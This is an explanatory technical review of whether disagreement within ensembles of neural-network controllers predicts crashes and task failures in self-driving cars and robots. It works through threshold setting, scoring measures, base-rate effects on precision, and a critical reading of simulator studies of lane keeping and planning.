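# Does Ensemble Disagreement Predict Real Control Failures? Evidence from Driving, Manipulation and Locomotion

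## How a disagreement alarm works and how its predictions are scored

Many robots and self-driving vehicles use a learned controller, a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands such as a steering angle or a gripper movement. These networks can fail badly on *out-of-distribution* inputs, which are unlike their training data. A single network usually gives little sign of this, because a bad steering angle looks like any other number. Engineers therefore sometimes train several networks for the same job, called an *ensemble*, and run them side by side. *Disagreement* measures how much their outputs differ on the same input, and an *alarm* sounds when it crosses a threshold. The alarm can start a *handoff*, in which control passes to a person or a backup controller. (If the person starts the transfer, it is a *takeover*.) The method is simple, needs no recorded failures and works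 with almost any network. Researchers have to measure how often a real crash, fall or botched task follows the alarm, and how often the alarm sounds and no failure follows.

### From five outputs to a handoff

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the method that most robot studies follow. All members of the ensemble have the same architecture and train on the whole training set, but they start with different random weights and see the examples in a different order. The recommended default is five members. In the paper's experiments, training each member on its own random resample of the data, an older way of making ensembles diverse, made results worse.

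While the machine runs, every member gets the same input at the same moment. Call the outputs a₁ to a_N and their average ā. The usual disagreement score is the variance:

V = [(a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (a_N − ā)²] / N

Suppose five networks steer a car along a road much like the training roads, and their outputs are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees to the right. The average is 2.0 and V is 0.02. On a snowy road at night, the same networks output −6, 1, 2, 4 and 9 degrees. The average is still 2.0, so the car would receive the same command, but V is now 23.6. With a threshold of 1, the alarm sounds only on the snowy road.

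The threshold usually comes from runs in which nothing went wrong. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, cut simulated driving in sunny weather into short windows and took the highest score in each. They then fitted a probability curve to those scores and, in the setting that worked best for their five-network ensembles, set the threshold at the level that only one normal window in 1,000 should exceed. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) instead uses the highest score from 19 successful runs as the threshold. A twentieth successful run under the same conditions has a 1-in-20 chance of scoring higher than the other 19, so the expected rate of false alarms is at most 5%. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods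 for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee doesn't cover the share of failures caught, and it no longer holds once conditions change, which is when an alarm matters most.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets a novice controller act only while V stays below a threshold and the novice's average action stays close enough to an expert's. Otherwise the expert acts. A deployed car does not have an expert action to compare with at every step, so its alarm has to rely on V alone.

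### Why the members should differ on unfamiliar inputs

Training pushes every member towards the same answers on the training data, but nothing pushes them to match elsewhere. Far from the data, their different random starts should lead them to different answers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by training ensembles on images of handwritten digits and then feeding them letters. The combined predictions were less certain on the letters, and adding networks made them less certain still. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. This matters for safety because members can agree almost unanimously on a wrong answer even when the input is of a new kind.

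Uncertainty that comes from missing training data is *epistemic*, and more data of the right sort would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the data themselves (sensor noise, say, or an ambiguous lane marking) and stays however much data one collects. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, define the epistemic part by subtraction: take the uncertainty of the members' pooled prediction and remove the average uncertainty of the members taken singly. For networks that output a noise estimate σᵢ² next to each prediction, the same split works with variances:

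total variance = average of the σᵢ² + V

The first term is noise and V is disagreement. Without the split, a high reading could come from gaps in what the networks have learned or from a noisy sensor (*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, 2025). Many robot ensembles have no noise output. Grewal and colleagues, for example, trained each network on squared steering error alone and used only the variance across the networks' predictions. On a toy curve-fitting problem, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found that this variance, computed from five such networks, was a poorer guide to uncertainty than a variance the networks had learned to predict.

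Variance is also misleading when several actions are equally good. Suppose there is an obstacle in the middle of the road, and three members steer 10 degrees right while two steer 10 degrees left. V is 96, four times its value on the snowy road, although each network would drive safely past. If the car follows the average, 2 degrees right, it may well hit the obstacle, so a handoff would be reasonable in that case. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise the same problem for a single network that samples many candidate actions. They replace variance with entropy, which stays low when the samples fall into a few tight clusters. Menda and colleagues assume that the expert mostly has one preferred action.

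A more basic worry is that the formula for V does not compare the input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, therefore argues that experiments are needed to check whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. It adds that members that converge to similar solutions will give a narrow spread around a shared error. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found members that had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing as conditions shifted and errors grew.

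*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and objects to the whole interpretation. It shows that disagreement collapses below the true epistemic uncertainty where training determines the answer. Elsewhere, disagreement is noise left over from the networks' random starts, and its scale depends on an optimiser setting. Neither result concerns robots, and V can predict crashes without measuring epistemic uncertainty correctly. But if the theory gives no assurance that V tracks that uncertainty, the case for the alarm has to rest on counts of actual failures.

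Inferring danger from unfamiliarity requires a further assumption, which Menda and colleagues state openly. They assume that experts keep away from failure states, so a state unlike any in the expert's record is probably closer to one. This is plausible for a car drifting towards a wall, but less so for a robot arm that meets a slightly larger block, since learned controllers cope with some novelty.

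### Four outcomes and the scores built on them

Scoring requires a definition of failure, which varies between studies. Each run or window of time then has one of four outcomes: a true alarm (an alarm followed by a failure), a false alarm (an alarm with no failure after it), a missed failure (a failure with no alarm before it), or a correct silence (no alarm and no failure).

Römer, Kobras and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm at sorting blocks in 400 runs. In 100 runs the set-up was familiar, and the arm succeeded 89% of the time. In the other 300 they changed the blocks' dimensions or the position of the target boxes, and the arm still succeeded 57% of the time. A hypothetical alarm that recognised every changed set-up perfectly would sound in all 300 of those runs and stay silent in the other 100. It would produce 129 true alarms, 171 false alarms, 11 missed failures and 89 correct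 silences.

| Measure | Formula | Imagined alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | true alarms ÷ all failures | 129/140 = 92% |
| Precision | true alarms ÷ all alarms | 129/300 = 43% |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all successes | 171/260 = 66% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + share of successes without an alarm) ÷ 2 | (92% + 34%)/2 = 63% |

So even a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would predict failure poorly on this task, because most of its alarms would be false. Real ensembles also make errors in detecting unfamiliarity.

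Balanced accuracy keeps an alarm from looking better than it is when failed and successful runs are unequal in number. The evaluation set in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* has 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. An alarm that sounded in every run would score 100% recall, 80% precision and 80% plain accuracy on it, but only 50% balanced accuracy, which is chance level.

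Unlike all of these figures, AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. If two failed runs score 9 and 4 and three successful runs score 1, 3 and 5, then the failed run has the higher score in five of the six pairs, and AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Each run needs a single score, but disagreement changes from moment to moment, so *Foresight* (2026), a study of failure detection in robot manipulation, takes the maximum over the run. A high AUROC means that some threshold would separate failures from successes fairly well, but not that anyone could have found that threshold before deployment.

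False-alarm rates per window and per run are not comparable. If windows were independent, an alarm that sounds falsely in one window per 1,000 would have about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm in a one-minute run of one-second windows, and about a 97% chance in an hour-long run.

*Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the failure. Grewal and colleagues look at windows of up to three seconds before the car leaves the road, because earlier work in the same simulator found three seconds sufficient at 30 miles per hour (about 40 metres of road). Manipulation studies more often report detection time, measured from the start of the run to the first alarm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts an alarm as true if it comes at any point in a run that ends in failure, even if it comes in the first second and something unrelated to the failure triggered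 it. An alarm that goes off too easily will therefore have a short detection time. *ReAP* (2026) partly guards against this by also reporting a combined score that rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms. It gives detection times as fractions of the run and counts every missed failure as 1, the latest possible value.

### Rare failures and the precision of an alarm

Precision depends on the *base rate*, which is how often failures occur where the alarm is used. The five-network ensembles of Grewal and colleagues had an average recall of 94% at a threshold meant to allow one false alarm per 1,000 normal windows. If the ensembles meet that target and each window lasts one second, an hour of normal operation has 3,600 windows and would produce 3.6 false alarms on average.

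precision = (recall × failures per hour) ÷ (recall × failures per hour + false alarms per hour)

With one failure an hour, precision is 0.94 ÷ (0.94 + 3.6), or about 21%. With one failure per 100 hours, it is 0.0094 ÷ (0.0094 + 3.6), or about 0.26%, so roughly one alarm in 380 would precede a failure. In a test set with as many pre-failure windows as normal ones, the same alarm would have a precision of 99.9%. Its balanced accuracy would be 97% in all three settings, because balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate.

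At one failure per 100 hours, even perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.26% to 0.28%. To reach 50% precision, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one window in 380,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concludes that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that detects computer break-ins. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that car collisions are so rare that even if a warning system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate, most of its warnings will be false, and drivers dislike false warnings.

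One failure per 100 hours is also a high rate for a mature vehicle. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 47 actual or simulated contacts over 6.1 million miles of automated driving in the Phoenix area. At an assumed average of 30 miles per hour, that is one contact in more than 4,000 hours, and the alarm above would sound some 17,000 times for each contact it predicted. This figure is crude, because false alarms tend to come in clusters that a person would experience as one interruption, and because many of the contacts were other drivers hitting a stationary or slower Waymo car, which no steering ensemble could be expected to predict. Neither point accounts for a difference of four orders of magnitude between alarms and predicted contacts.

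Precision measured on a test set full of failures therefore does not carry over to deployment, and the false-alarm rate may not either. Grewal and colleagues measured an average precision of 78% for the five-network ensembles. They note that precision in abnormal conditions mostly falls short of what the threshold would suggest, because they had set the threshold on sunny driving. A reader can take recall and the false-alarm rate under stated conditions from a test, then recalculate precision with a realistic base rate.

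### What would have happened without the handoff

Calculating precision also requires knowing, for each alarm, whether a failure was coming. When the driver takes over and steers the car safely through the snow, there is no record of what the networks would have done over the next ten seconds. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) defines an alarm as true if the robot would have failed on its own and false if it would have succeeded, but neither outcome can be observed after a handoff.

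The cleanest way to check whether an alarm was right is to let the run finish. Thompson and colleagues show a tissue manipulation that triggered a request for help, continued without a human, and failed. This can be done in a simulator or with a piece of chicken on a bench, but not with a patient or on a public road. A common variant is to record complete runs first and apply the alarm afterwards, as in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, which labels each run by its final state. This gives real outcomes but doesn't test the handoff, so it can't show whether a person could have rescued the task in time.

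When letting the machine fail is too dangerous, researchers can replay the event in simulation instead. Each time a Waymo operator switched off automated driving, Schwall and colleagues fed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the driving software and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they used a model of human braking and swerving to estimate how that person would have reacted. In more than 99.9% of cases, the simulation produced no contact. They call such simulations informative but not definitive. The result depends on the model of the other driver, which gave a single fixed response in this analysis, although real people's responses vary.

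That 99.9% is also a reason to be wary of the easiest substitute, which is to count every human takeover as a failure. Operators are supposed to act early, and they often take over when nothing would have gone wrong. Waymo's count includes every switch to manual driving, even routine ones, so the share of real near-misses among safety-motivated takeovers must be higher. Still, an alarm that predicts takeovers predicts human caution, and how often that caution coincides with danger is unknown. Labels that people add to recordings afterwards can be more accurate, provided the recording runs long enough to show the outcome.

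The network's prediction error is a weaker stand-in for failure. It is the gap between the network's steering angle and a human driver's, or between the next state it forecast and the one that followed. This measure is popular because it is easy to compute from recorded data and requires no crashes. How closely it relates to failure depends on the surroundings. Five degrees of steering error is harmless in an empty car park, but one degree beside a wall may wreck the car. Menda and colleagues built their method around this, arguing that the permissible deviation from the expert shrinks as the system nears an unsafe state. A correlation between disagreement and prediction error is evidence that the ensemble's spread reflects its mistakes, but it does not show which of those mistakes would have caused a crash.

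## Lane keeping in a driving simulator

In a driving simulator, researchers can let every failure happen and count how many were preceded by an alarm. Grewal and colleagues did this for 265 failures, in all of which the car drove off the track. These are real failures within the simulator, rather than a proxy such as steering error. Their five-network ensembles had an average recall of 94%, and recall remained high at lead times of one or two seconds. The 78% precision is harder to interpret because the paper gives two incompatible descriptions of how false alarms were counted.

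### The track and the 265 failures

The steering network is DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns a single front-camera image into a steering angle. Grewal and colleagues trained many copies on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving in Udacity's simulator. A human driver supplied the correct angle for each image. The images covered both directions of travel and included extra examples of recovery. The researchers tested only networks that could drive several sunny laps without crashing or leaving the track.

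Such networks rarely fail in sunshine, so someone has to provoke the failures. Earlier work had done so in three ways, and the study reused those runs:

- *Severe weather:* 21 laps under seven conditions, including snow, a day–night cycle, and the two combined.
- *Moderate weather:* 30 laps, ten each in rain, fog and snow, without the strong changes in brightness.
- *Faulty networks:* sunny laps with DAVE-2 networks that researchers had deliberately spoiled, a technique that software engineers call mutation testing.

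The simulator labels every image as on or off the track. Scoring uses only the seconds before each departure, and a lap with several departures counts several times.

The ensembles scored camera images from laps that another network had driven. They seem never to have driven the cars that failed, since the runs already existed and the ensembles needed newly trained networks. In deployment the ensemble would steer, probably with its average output, and it would fail in different places. If all five members agree on the correct steering angle while the recorded network heads off the track, that counts as a missed failure, though the ensemble might have avoided it. On laps driven by a faulty network, the ensemble has none of that network's defects, so its disagreement can only reflect where the network has put the car, for example at an angle to the road that is rare in the training images.

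### From sunny laps to a threshold

Each run yields one disagreement score per image. Grewal and colleagues use the highest score in each window because averaging over the window had worked less well in earlier work. The probability curve that they fit to the sunny scores is a Gamma distribution, a lopsided curve for positive quantities with a long right tail:

p(x) = x^(κ−1) · e^(−x/θ) ÷ (Γ(κ) · θ^κ)

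Here κ sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it, and Γ(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The threshold is the score below which a chosen share of the area under the curve lies. The paper calls this share the confidence level. If κ is 2 and sunny windows have an average score of 0.02, the threshold is 0.047 at 95% confidence, 0.066 at 99% and 0.092 at 99.9%. The study tested five levels, from 95% to 99.999%.

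The Gamma curve comes from an older alarm called SelfOracle, which measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) argues that the error at each pixel roughly follows a bell curve, so the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a Gamma distribution. Disagreement is also an average of squares, so a similar argument could apply to it. The fit is still an approximation, because the highest of many Gamma-distributed scores does not itself follow a Gamma distribution, and scores on neighbouring images are unlikely to be independent.

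Each benchmark's threshold is also an extrapolation from one sunny run. The threshold is meant to be the score that only one normal window in 1,000 exceeds. In a separate timing test, two sunny laps produced 11,031 images, so one lap has about 5,500. That makes fewer than 1,000 one-second windows at any rate above six images a second. If the sunny runs were about a lap long, the threshold lies beyond most or all of the data, and its position depends on the assumed shape of the score distribution's tail. A few more hours of sunny driving in the simulator would have been enough to check it directly.

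### Ensembles beside three other alarms

The study compared ensembles with three other methods. One of them, *Monte Carlo dropout*, needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, the network gives a slightly different steering angle each time it processes the same image, and the variance over many passes is the score. The best version in the study switched off 5% of neurons and made 32 passes.

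SelfOracle monitors images with a second network, an autoencoder, and does not use the steering network. The autoencoder compresses each image and then rebuilds it. After training on sunny images, it rebuilds sunny roads well but snowy ones badly, and a large error triggers the alarm. In Stocco and Calzana's original evaluation on 72 simulations, SelfOracle predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal driving.

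The third rival is *ThirdEye*, by Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022). It uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the steering angle. Unusual maps raise the score. In the original paper, they claimed that ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead.

The averages below cover all three benchmarks and lead times of one, two and three seconds.

| Alarm | Confidence level | Precision | Recall | F3 |
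|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 99.9% | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 99.9% | 79% | 96% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 99.9% | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 99% | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 99% | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 95% | 24% | 88% | 66% |

F3 combines precision and recall in one number:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall ÷ (9 × precision + recall)

The weight of 9 on precision in the denominator means that low recall reduces F3 much more than low precision does. An alarm with 42% precision and 100% recall has an F3 of about 88%, while one with 100% precision and 42% recall has an F3 of about 45%. Grewal and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that a missed failure is far worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a single event, but drivers who get many false alarms may stop responding to true ones.

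A constant alarm can also get a high F3. If half of all windows came just before a failure, an alarm that sounded in every window would have an F3 of 91%, one point above the five-member ensembles. Pre-failure windows were rarer than that, at least in bad weather. In moderate weather, ThirdEye had 13% precision and 87% recall one second ahead, which requires roughly six or more normal windows for every pre-failure window. With that mix, a constant alarm would have an F3 of roughly 63% at most. The five-member ensembles averaged 89% on this benchmark, so they were clearly much better than a constant alarm. Monte Carlo dropout averaged 67%, which is hardly better than a constant alarm.

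Dropout's recall is almost as high as the ensembles', so their advantage is nearly all in precision. Dropout's looser threshold may explain some of that gap, but each method is shown at the confidence level where it performed best, and stricter levels made dropout worse overall.

Choosing the best settings after the fact also inflates the figures a little. The study tested 13 ensemble sizes between 2 and 120 members and 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, then reported the top three of each, apparently chosen on the same failures that produced the final scores. An engineer who has to choose settings before seeing any failures should expect somewhat worse results. This probably affects the dropout figures more, because the ensembles did well at all five confidence levels.

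The results also depend on the scoring rules. Earlier studies used windows of 15 images, but the three sets of runs came from machines with different frame rates, so 15 images did not always cover the same amount of time. Grewal and colleagues switched to windows measured in seconds, and acknowledge that this changed the baselines' results. ThirdEye's average recall in the new comparison is 88%, ten percentage points below the figure originally reported.

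An ensemble of networks this small needs little computation or memory. Five members took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop processor, compared with 13.6 for 32 dropout passes and 17.7 for 50 members. Each DAVE-2 copy takes up only 4.7 megabytes. Five copies of a much larger driving model could be too slow or take up too much memory.

### Were there really no false alarms?

The abstract states that the ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few members. Only some of the detailed results support this. Each cell below gives precision, then recall.

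| Benchmark and ensemble | 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather, 5 members | 42%, 100% | 42%, 100% | 43%, 100% |
| Severe weather, 50 members | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Moderate weather, 5 members | 100%, 100% | 100%, 97% | 72%, 70% |
| Moderate weather, 50 members | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 72%, 70% |
| Faulty networks, 5 members | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 100%, 81% |
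| Faulty networks, 50 members | 100%, 100% | 100%, 97% | 94%, 81% |

In severe weather, 58% of the alarms from a five-member ensemble were false, and a ten-member ensemble did no better. A fifty-member ensemble raised no false alarms in severe weather, but it raised some at three seconds on the other two benchmarks. The headline precision of 78% is the plain average of the precisions on the three benchmarks (42%, 91% and 100%) and is not close to any of them.

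The meaning of these percentages depends on where the false alarms came from, and the paper gives two accounts that can't both be right for the same column of figures. In the methods section, Grewal and colleagues say they counted false alarms on normal sunny runs, but in the results section they say they measured precision in anomalous conditions. Their conclusion also refers to a "low or zero" false-alarm rate in anomalous conditions.

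The source of the false alarms matters a great deal. If they came from sunny runs, the alarm only had to distinguish the seconds before a failure in a snowstorm from ordinary seconds in sunshine, and a snow detector would score perfectly without predicting anything about the car. If they came from the weather runs, the alarm had to stay silent, as a driver would want, while the car drove safely through snow, and sound only when the car was about to leave the track.

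It is unclear from the numbers whether the false alarms came from the sunny laps or the bad-weather laps. A sunny lap has a few hundred one-second windows, so a threshold that one normal window in 1,000 should exceed would produce less than one false alarm per lap. If each of the 21 severe-weather laps contained a single failure, a precision of 42% would require 29 false alarms. Either the Gamma curve fitted the sunny scores very badly, or those alarms occurred during the severe-weather laps. In moderate weather, precision fell from 100% to 72% between lead times of two and three seconds, which would also be strange if the same sunny laps supplied the false alarms at every lead time.

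However, the 50-member ensemble had perfect precision and recall in severe weather at all three lead times. If the false alarms came from the weather runs, then 50 networks agreed closely enough through snow and darkness to stay below the threshold until seconds before each failure, while five and ten networks of the same design did not. That is hard to believe. Counting false alarms in the sunny runs offers a simpler explanation, since the variance over 50 outputs fluctuates less than the variance over five and would seldom cross the threshold by chance. The code and data are public, so a reader could settle the question in a few days.

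SelfOracle has no information about what the steering network is doing, yet in severe weather its F3 was 92%, ahead of the 87% for ensembles of five and ten. This shows how well an alarm can perform by recognising bad weather. With faulty networks in sunshine, where the scenery offers few clues, SelfOracle's recall dropped to 57% and its precision to 65%, while the five-member ensembles reached 92% recall and 100% precision. This is the study's best evidence that disagreement detects more than the weather, since the normal and failing laps both took place in sunshine.

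### Three seconds out

Recall falls as the required lead time grows. Averaged over the benchmarks, the five-member ensembles caught 100% of failures one second ahead, 97% two seconds ahead and 84% three seconds ahead. At three seconds, the ten-member ensemble caught 88% and the fifty-member ensemble caught 84%, so increasing the ensemble from five to fifty members did not give earlier warning.

The paper is somewhat unclear about what "three seconds ahead" covers. The simpler reading is a one-second window that begins three seconds before the failure. On that reading, when the alarm missed a failure at three seconds, it often went off a second or two later. If the phrase meant the whole of the last three seconds, the window would include the final second, in which the ensembles detected every failure, and recall could fall only if the threshold rose with the length of the window.

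But late alarms may be of little use, because one second before a departure the car is about 13 metres from leaving the track. By the three-second standard of Grewal and colleagues, the relevant recall is closer to 84% than to the average of 94%. In moderate weather (ordinary rain, fog and snow), it is 70% for a five-member ensemble, so nearly a third of failures had no alarm when a handoff would have had a good chance of working.

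In severe weather, recall stays at 100% at lead times of up to three seconds. This may only mean that disagreement was high from the start of the lap, since an alarm that sounds continuously will precede every failure at any lead time. The 42% precision of the small ensembles fits this explanation if the false alarms came from the weather runs. Moderate weather and faulty networks are better tests of anticipation, and recall declines on both.

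### How far the result reaches

The study covers one simulator, one network design, a constant speed of 30 miles per hour and one task, staying on a track without other traffic. There were more than three failures per lap. Failures would be much rarer on a working vehicle, so precision would be far lower, and the study does not establish whether any of its figures hold on a physical car. About 50 of the 70-odd runs took place in bad weather that was absent from the networks' training data. Disagreement should predict failures well in those runs, because the weather causes both the unfamiliar images and the failures. The evaluation includes no cases of a healthy network leaving a familiar road in good weather. Grewal and colleagues name the small number of driving systems and the single simulator as limits on how far the results generalise.

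Later work has tested some of these findings, but mostly with other scores or outcomes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides some support for the advantage of ensembles over dropout. It weights a driving model's errors by the model's uncertainty to predict how well the model will drive. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation with driving score from 0.69 to 0.80. This metric predicts a model's overall driving quality, so the result does not show that an ensemble would identify the moment before a crash.

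*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) tested dropout on a much larger scale, in 113,000 simulated episodes with many interacting cars. It sorted the episodes by uncertainty and found failures (collisions, leaving the road or not finishing) in 1.01% of the lowest tenth and 14.96% of the highest, with a steady rise in between. This is good evidence that uncertainty and failure go together even when most episodes end well. However, if an alarm sounded for the top tenth of episodes, about 85% of its warnings would be false. It would also miss at least about 38% of failures, because each of the other nine tenths has a failure rate of at least 1.01%. The sorting also uses complete episodes, so it doesn't show how early an alarm could warn of a failure.

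*Evaluating the Robustness of Uncertainty Quantification-Based Misbehavior Predictors for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a stress test of the original result, although it used dropout and no ensembles. Its search program generates cases in which the network is uncertain but drives correctly, and cases in which it is certain but wrong. Across seven simulations, the uncertain but correct cases lowered F3 by 18 points, a large drop for a measure that gives precision so little weight. Starting from the 37% precision and 92% recall in the table of averages, and with recall unchanged, that drop would leave precision at about 16%. Searching for such cases exaggerates how often they occur, but the result shows that an alarm that performs well on average can be easy to trigger falsely.

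SelfOracle has performed poorly on a newer kind of driving model, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), it flagged 3 of 9 unsafe cases and raised 16 false alarms in 91 safe ones, for a precision of 16%. Flagging 19 of the 100 cases at random would catch about 1.7 unsafe ones on average, so the result is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. The 2024 figures for any alarm, including ensembles, may not hold for newer driving models.

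Other work forecasts the danger directly. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) trains a separate model to predict a safety measure from the controller's outputs and its surroundings, in aviation as well as driving. *Temporal Multimodal Probabilistic Transformers for Safety Monitoring in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Ahmed, Roza and Mata, 2025) takes a similar approach to lane keeping in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, and uses ensembles to estimate the forecast's uncertainty. It compares 24 variants and finds that ensembles made the forecasts more robust but required considerably more computation. It forecasts the car's deviation from its lane, which is a proxy for failure, though a closer one than steering error. It reports how well the stated uncertainty matches the size of the forecast errors, which can't be compared with the precision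 and recall of an alarm.

None of these studies tests a five-member steering ensemble on a new set of road departures. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined two driving systems that plan a whole path instead of a single steering angle, and found that the variance of the path's endpoint predicted collisions only slightly better than chance. This is the most direct evidence on whether ensemble variance predicts crashes elsewhere, and also the least favourable.

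## Planners and reinforcement-learning drivers in unfamiliar traffic

A steering ensemble can disagree about an angle that makes no difference to safety. Researchers studying driving in traffic have therefore often measured disagreement about something closer to the outcome, such as a whole planned path, an action's expected reward, or the chance of a crash. In most of their experiments, the vehicle also changed its driving in response to disagreement, which makes it easy to confuse the claim that disagreement was higher before collisions with the claim that acting on it reduced them. A car that brakes at random moments will probably collide less too, so a fall in collisions doesn't prove that the signal predicted any. The studies from 2017 to 2021 show fairly well that acting on disagreement reduces collisions in simulation, though it makes vehicles wait somewhat longer. Their evidence that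 disagreement predicts collisions is mostly a plot and a few examples.

### Robust imitative planning

Filos, Tigas and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on recordings of expert driving (*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, 2020). Each network estimates how likely an expert is to drive a given path in the current scene. The path's score is the logarithm of that likelihood, and disagreement about the path is the variance of its scores across the networks.

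Robust imitative planning searches for a path that leads towards the goal and has a high combined score from several networks, without needing an alarm first. One version combines the scores by taking the lowest, and another takes the average. Suppose three networks score a sharp left turn at −1, −1 and −10, and all score slowing down at −3. A planner with only the first network would turn left. The turn's lowest score is −10 and its average is −4, both below −3, so both versions would slow down. The variance of the scores is 18 for the turn and 0 for slowing down.

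To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from an autopilot in one CARLA town, then had to drive 27 routes with features missing from the training data, such as roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns. The car drove each route ten times. The table gives the share of runs in which it reached its destination without an infraction, meaning an accident or a traffic violation.

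| Scenes | One network | Ensemble, lowest score | Ensemble, average score | Ensemble, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns (7 routes) | 74% | 87% | 84% | 69% |
| Busy town (11 routes) | 47% | 63% | 65% | 51% |
| Hills (4 routes) | 70% | 88% | 98% | 75% |
| Roundabouts (5 routes) | 20% | 42% | 38% | 6% |

The control in the last column also used several networks, but it judged each plan by its highest score, and it did no better overall than a single network. The gain therefore came from penalising plans that scored poorly with at least one network. Averaging works nearly as well as taking the lowest score because, on a logarithmic scale, one very low score lowers the average sharply.

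There is less evidence on prediction. Filos and colleagues define a *detection score*, the correlation between disagreement and infractions in four-second windows, but do not report its value. They collected 50 scenes per method that led to a crash and plotted the uncertainty four seconds before the accident. They call the ensemble's variance a useful detector and report that a single network's likelihood could not detect crashes. Four seconds is a good lead time, but they give no recall or false-alarm rate, so readers cannot compare this alarm with the lane-keeping ones.

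They also define a *recovery score*, the share of successes in new scenes where methods without an uncertainty estimate fail, but report only that their method scored higher than the baselines. As a rough substitute, the table shows that the lowest-score version cut the single network's failures by half on unusual turns, by 58% on hills, by 29% in the busy town and by 28% on roundabouts, where it still failed in more than half of the runs. These figures count all infractions, so the effect on collisions alone could be larger or smaller.

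A variant called AdaRIP does use an alarm. When the variance of the chosen plan crosses a threshold, the car follows CARLA's autopilot instead, and the networks then train on what the autopilot did. Success rose with the number of these demonstrations. The handoff and the extra training happened together, so the result does not show the effect of the handoff alone.

### A backup that stops at the junction

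Reinforcement-learning drivers learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where they are rewarded for getting through traffic and penalized for collisions. A network estimates the total future reward from each action, called its *value*. Because a collision lowers the value so much, disagreement about value is partly disagreement about whether the car will crash.

Carl-Johan Hoel, a researcher at Chalmers University and Volvo, and several co-authors built ensembles of ten such networks with *randomized priors*. Each member's estimate is a sum:

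Q_k = f_k + β × p_k

The network f_k is trained, while p_k keeps its initial random weights and β sets the strength of p_k's contribution. Training teaches f_k to cancel out p_k in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, where the members should therefore disagree. This directly addresses the worry that members with different starting weights may end up computing the same function. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, found that β and the number of members had little effect on driving in familiar traffic but determined how well the ensemble recognised dangerous situations in unfamiliar traffic. Testing only in familiar traffic would therefore not reveal that an ensemble was too small or too uniform.

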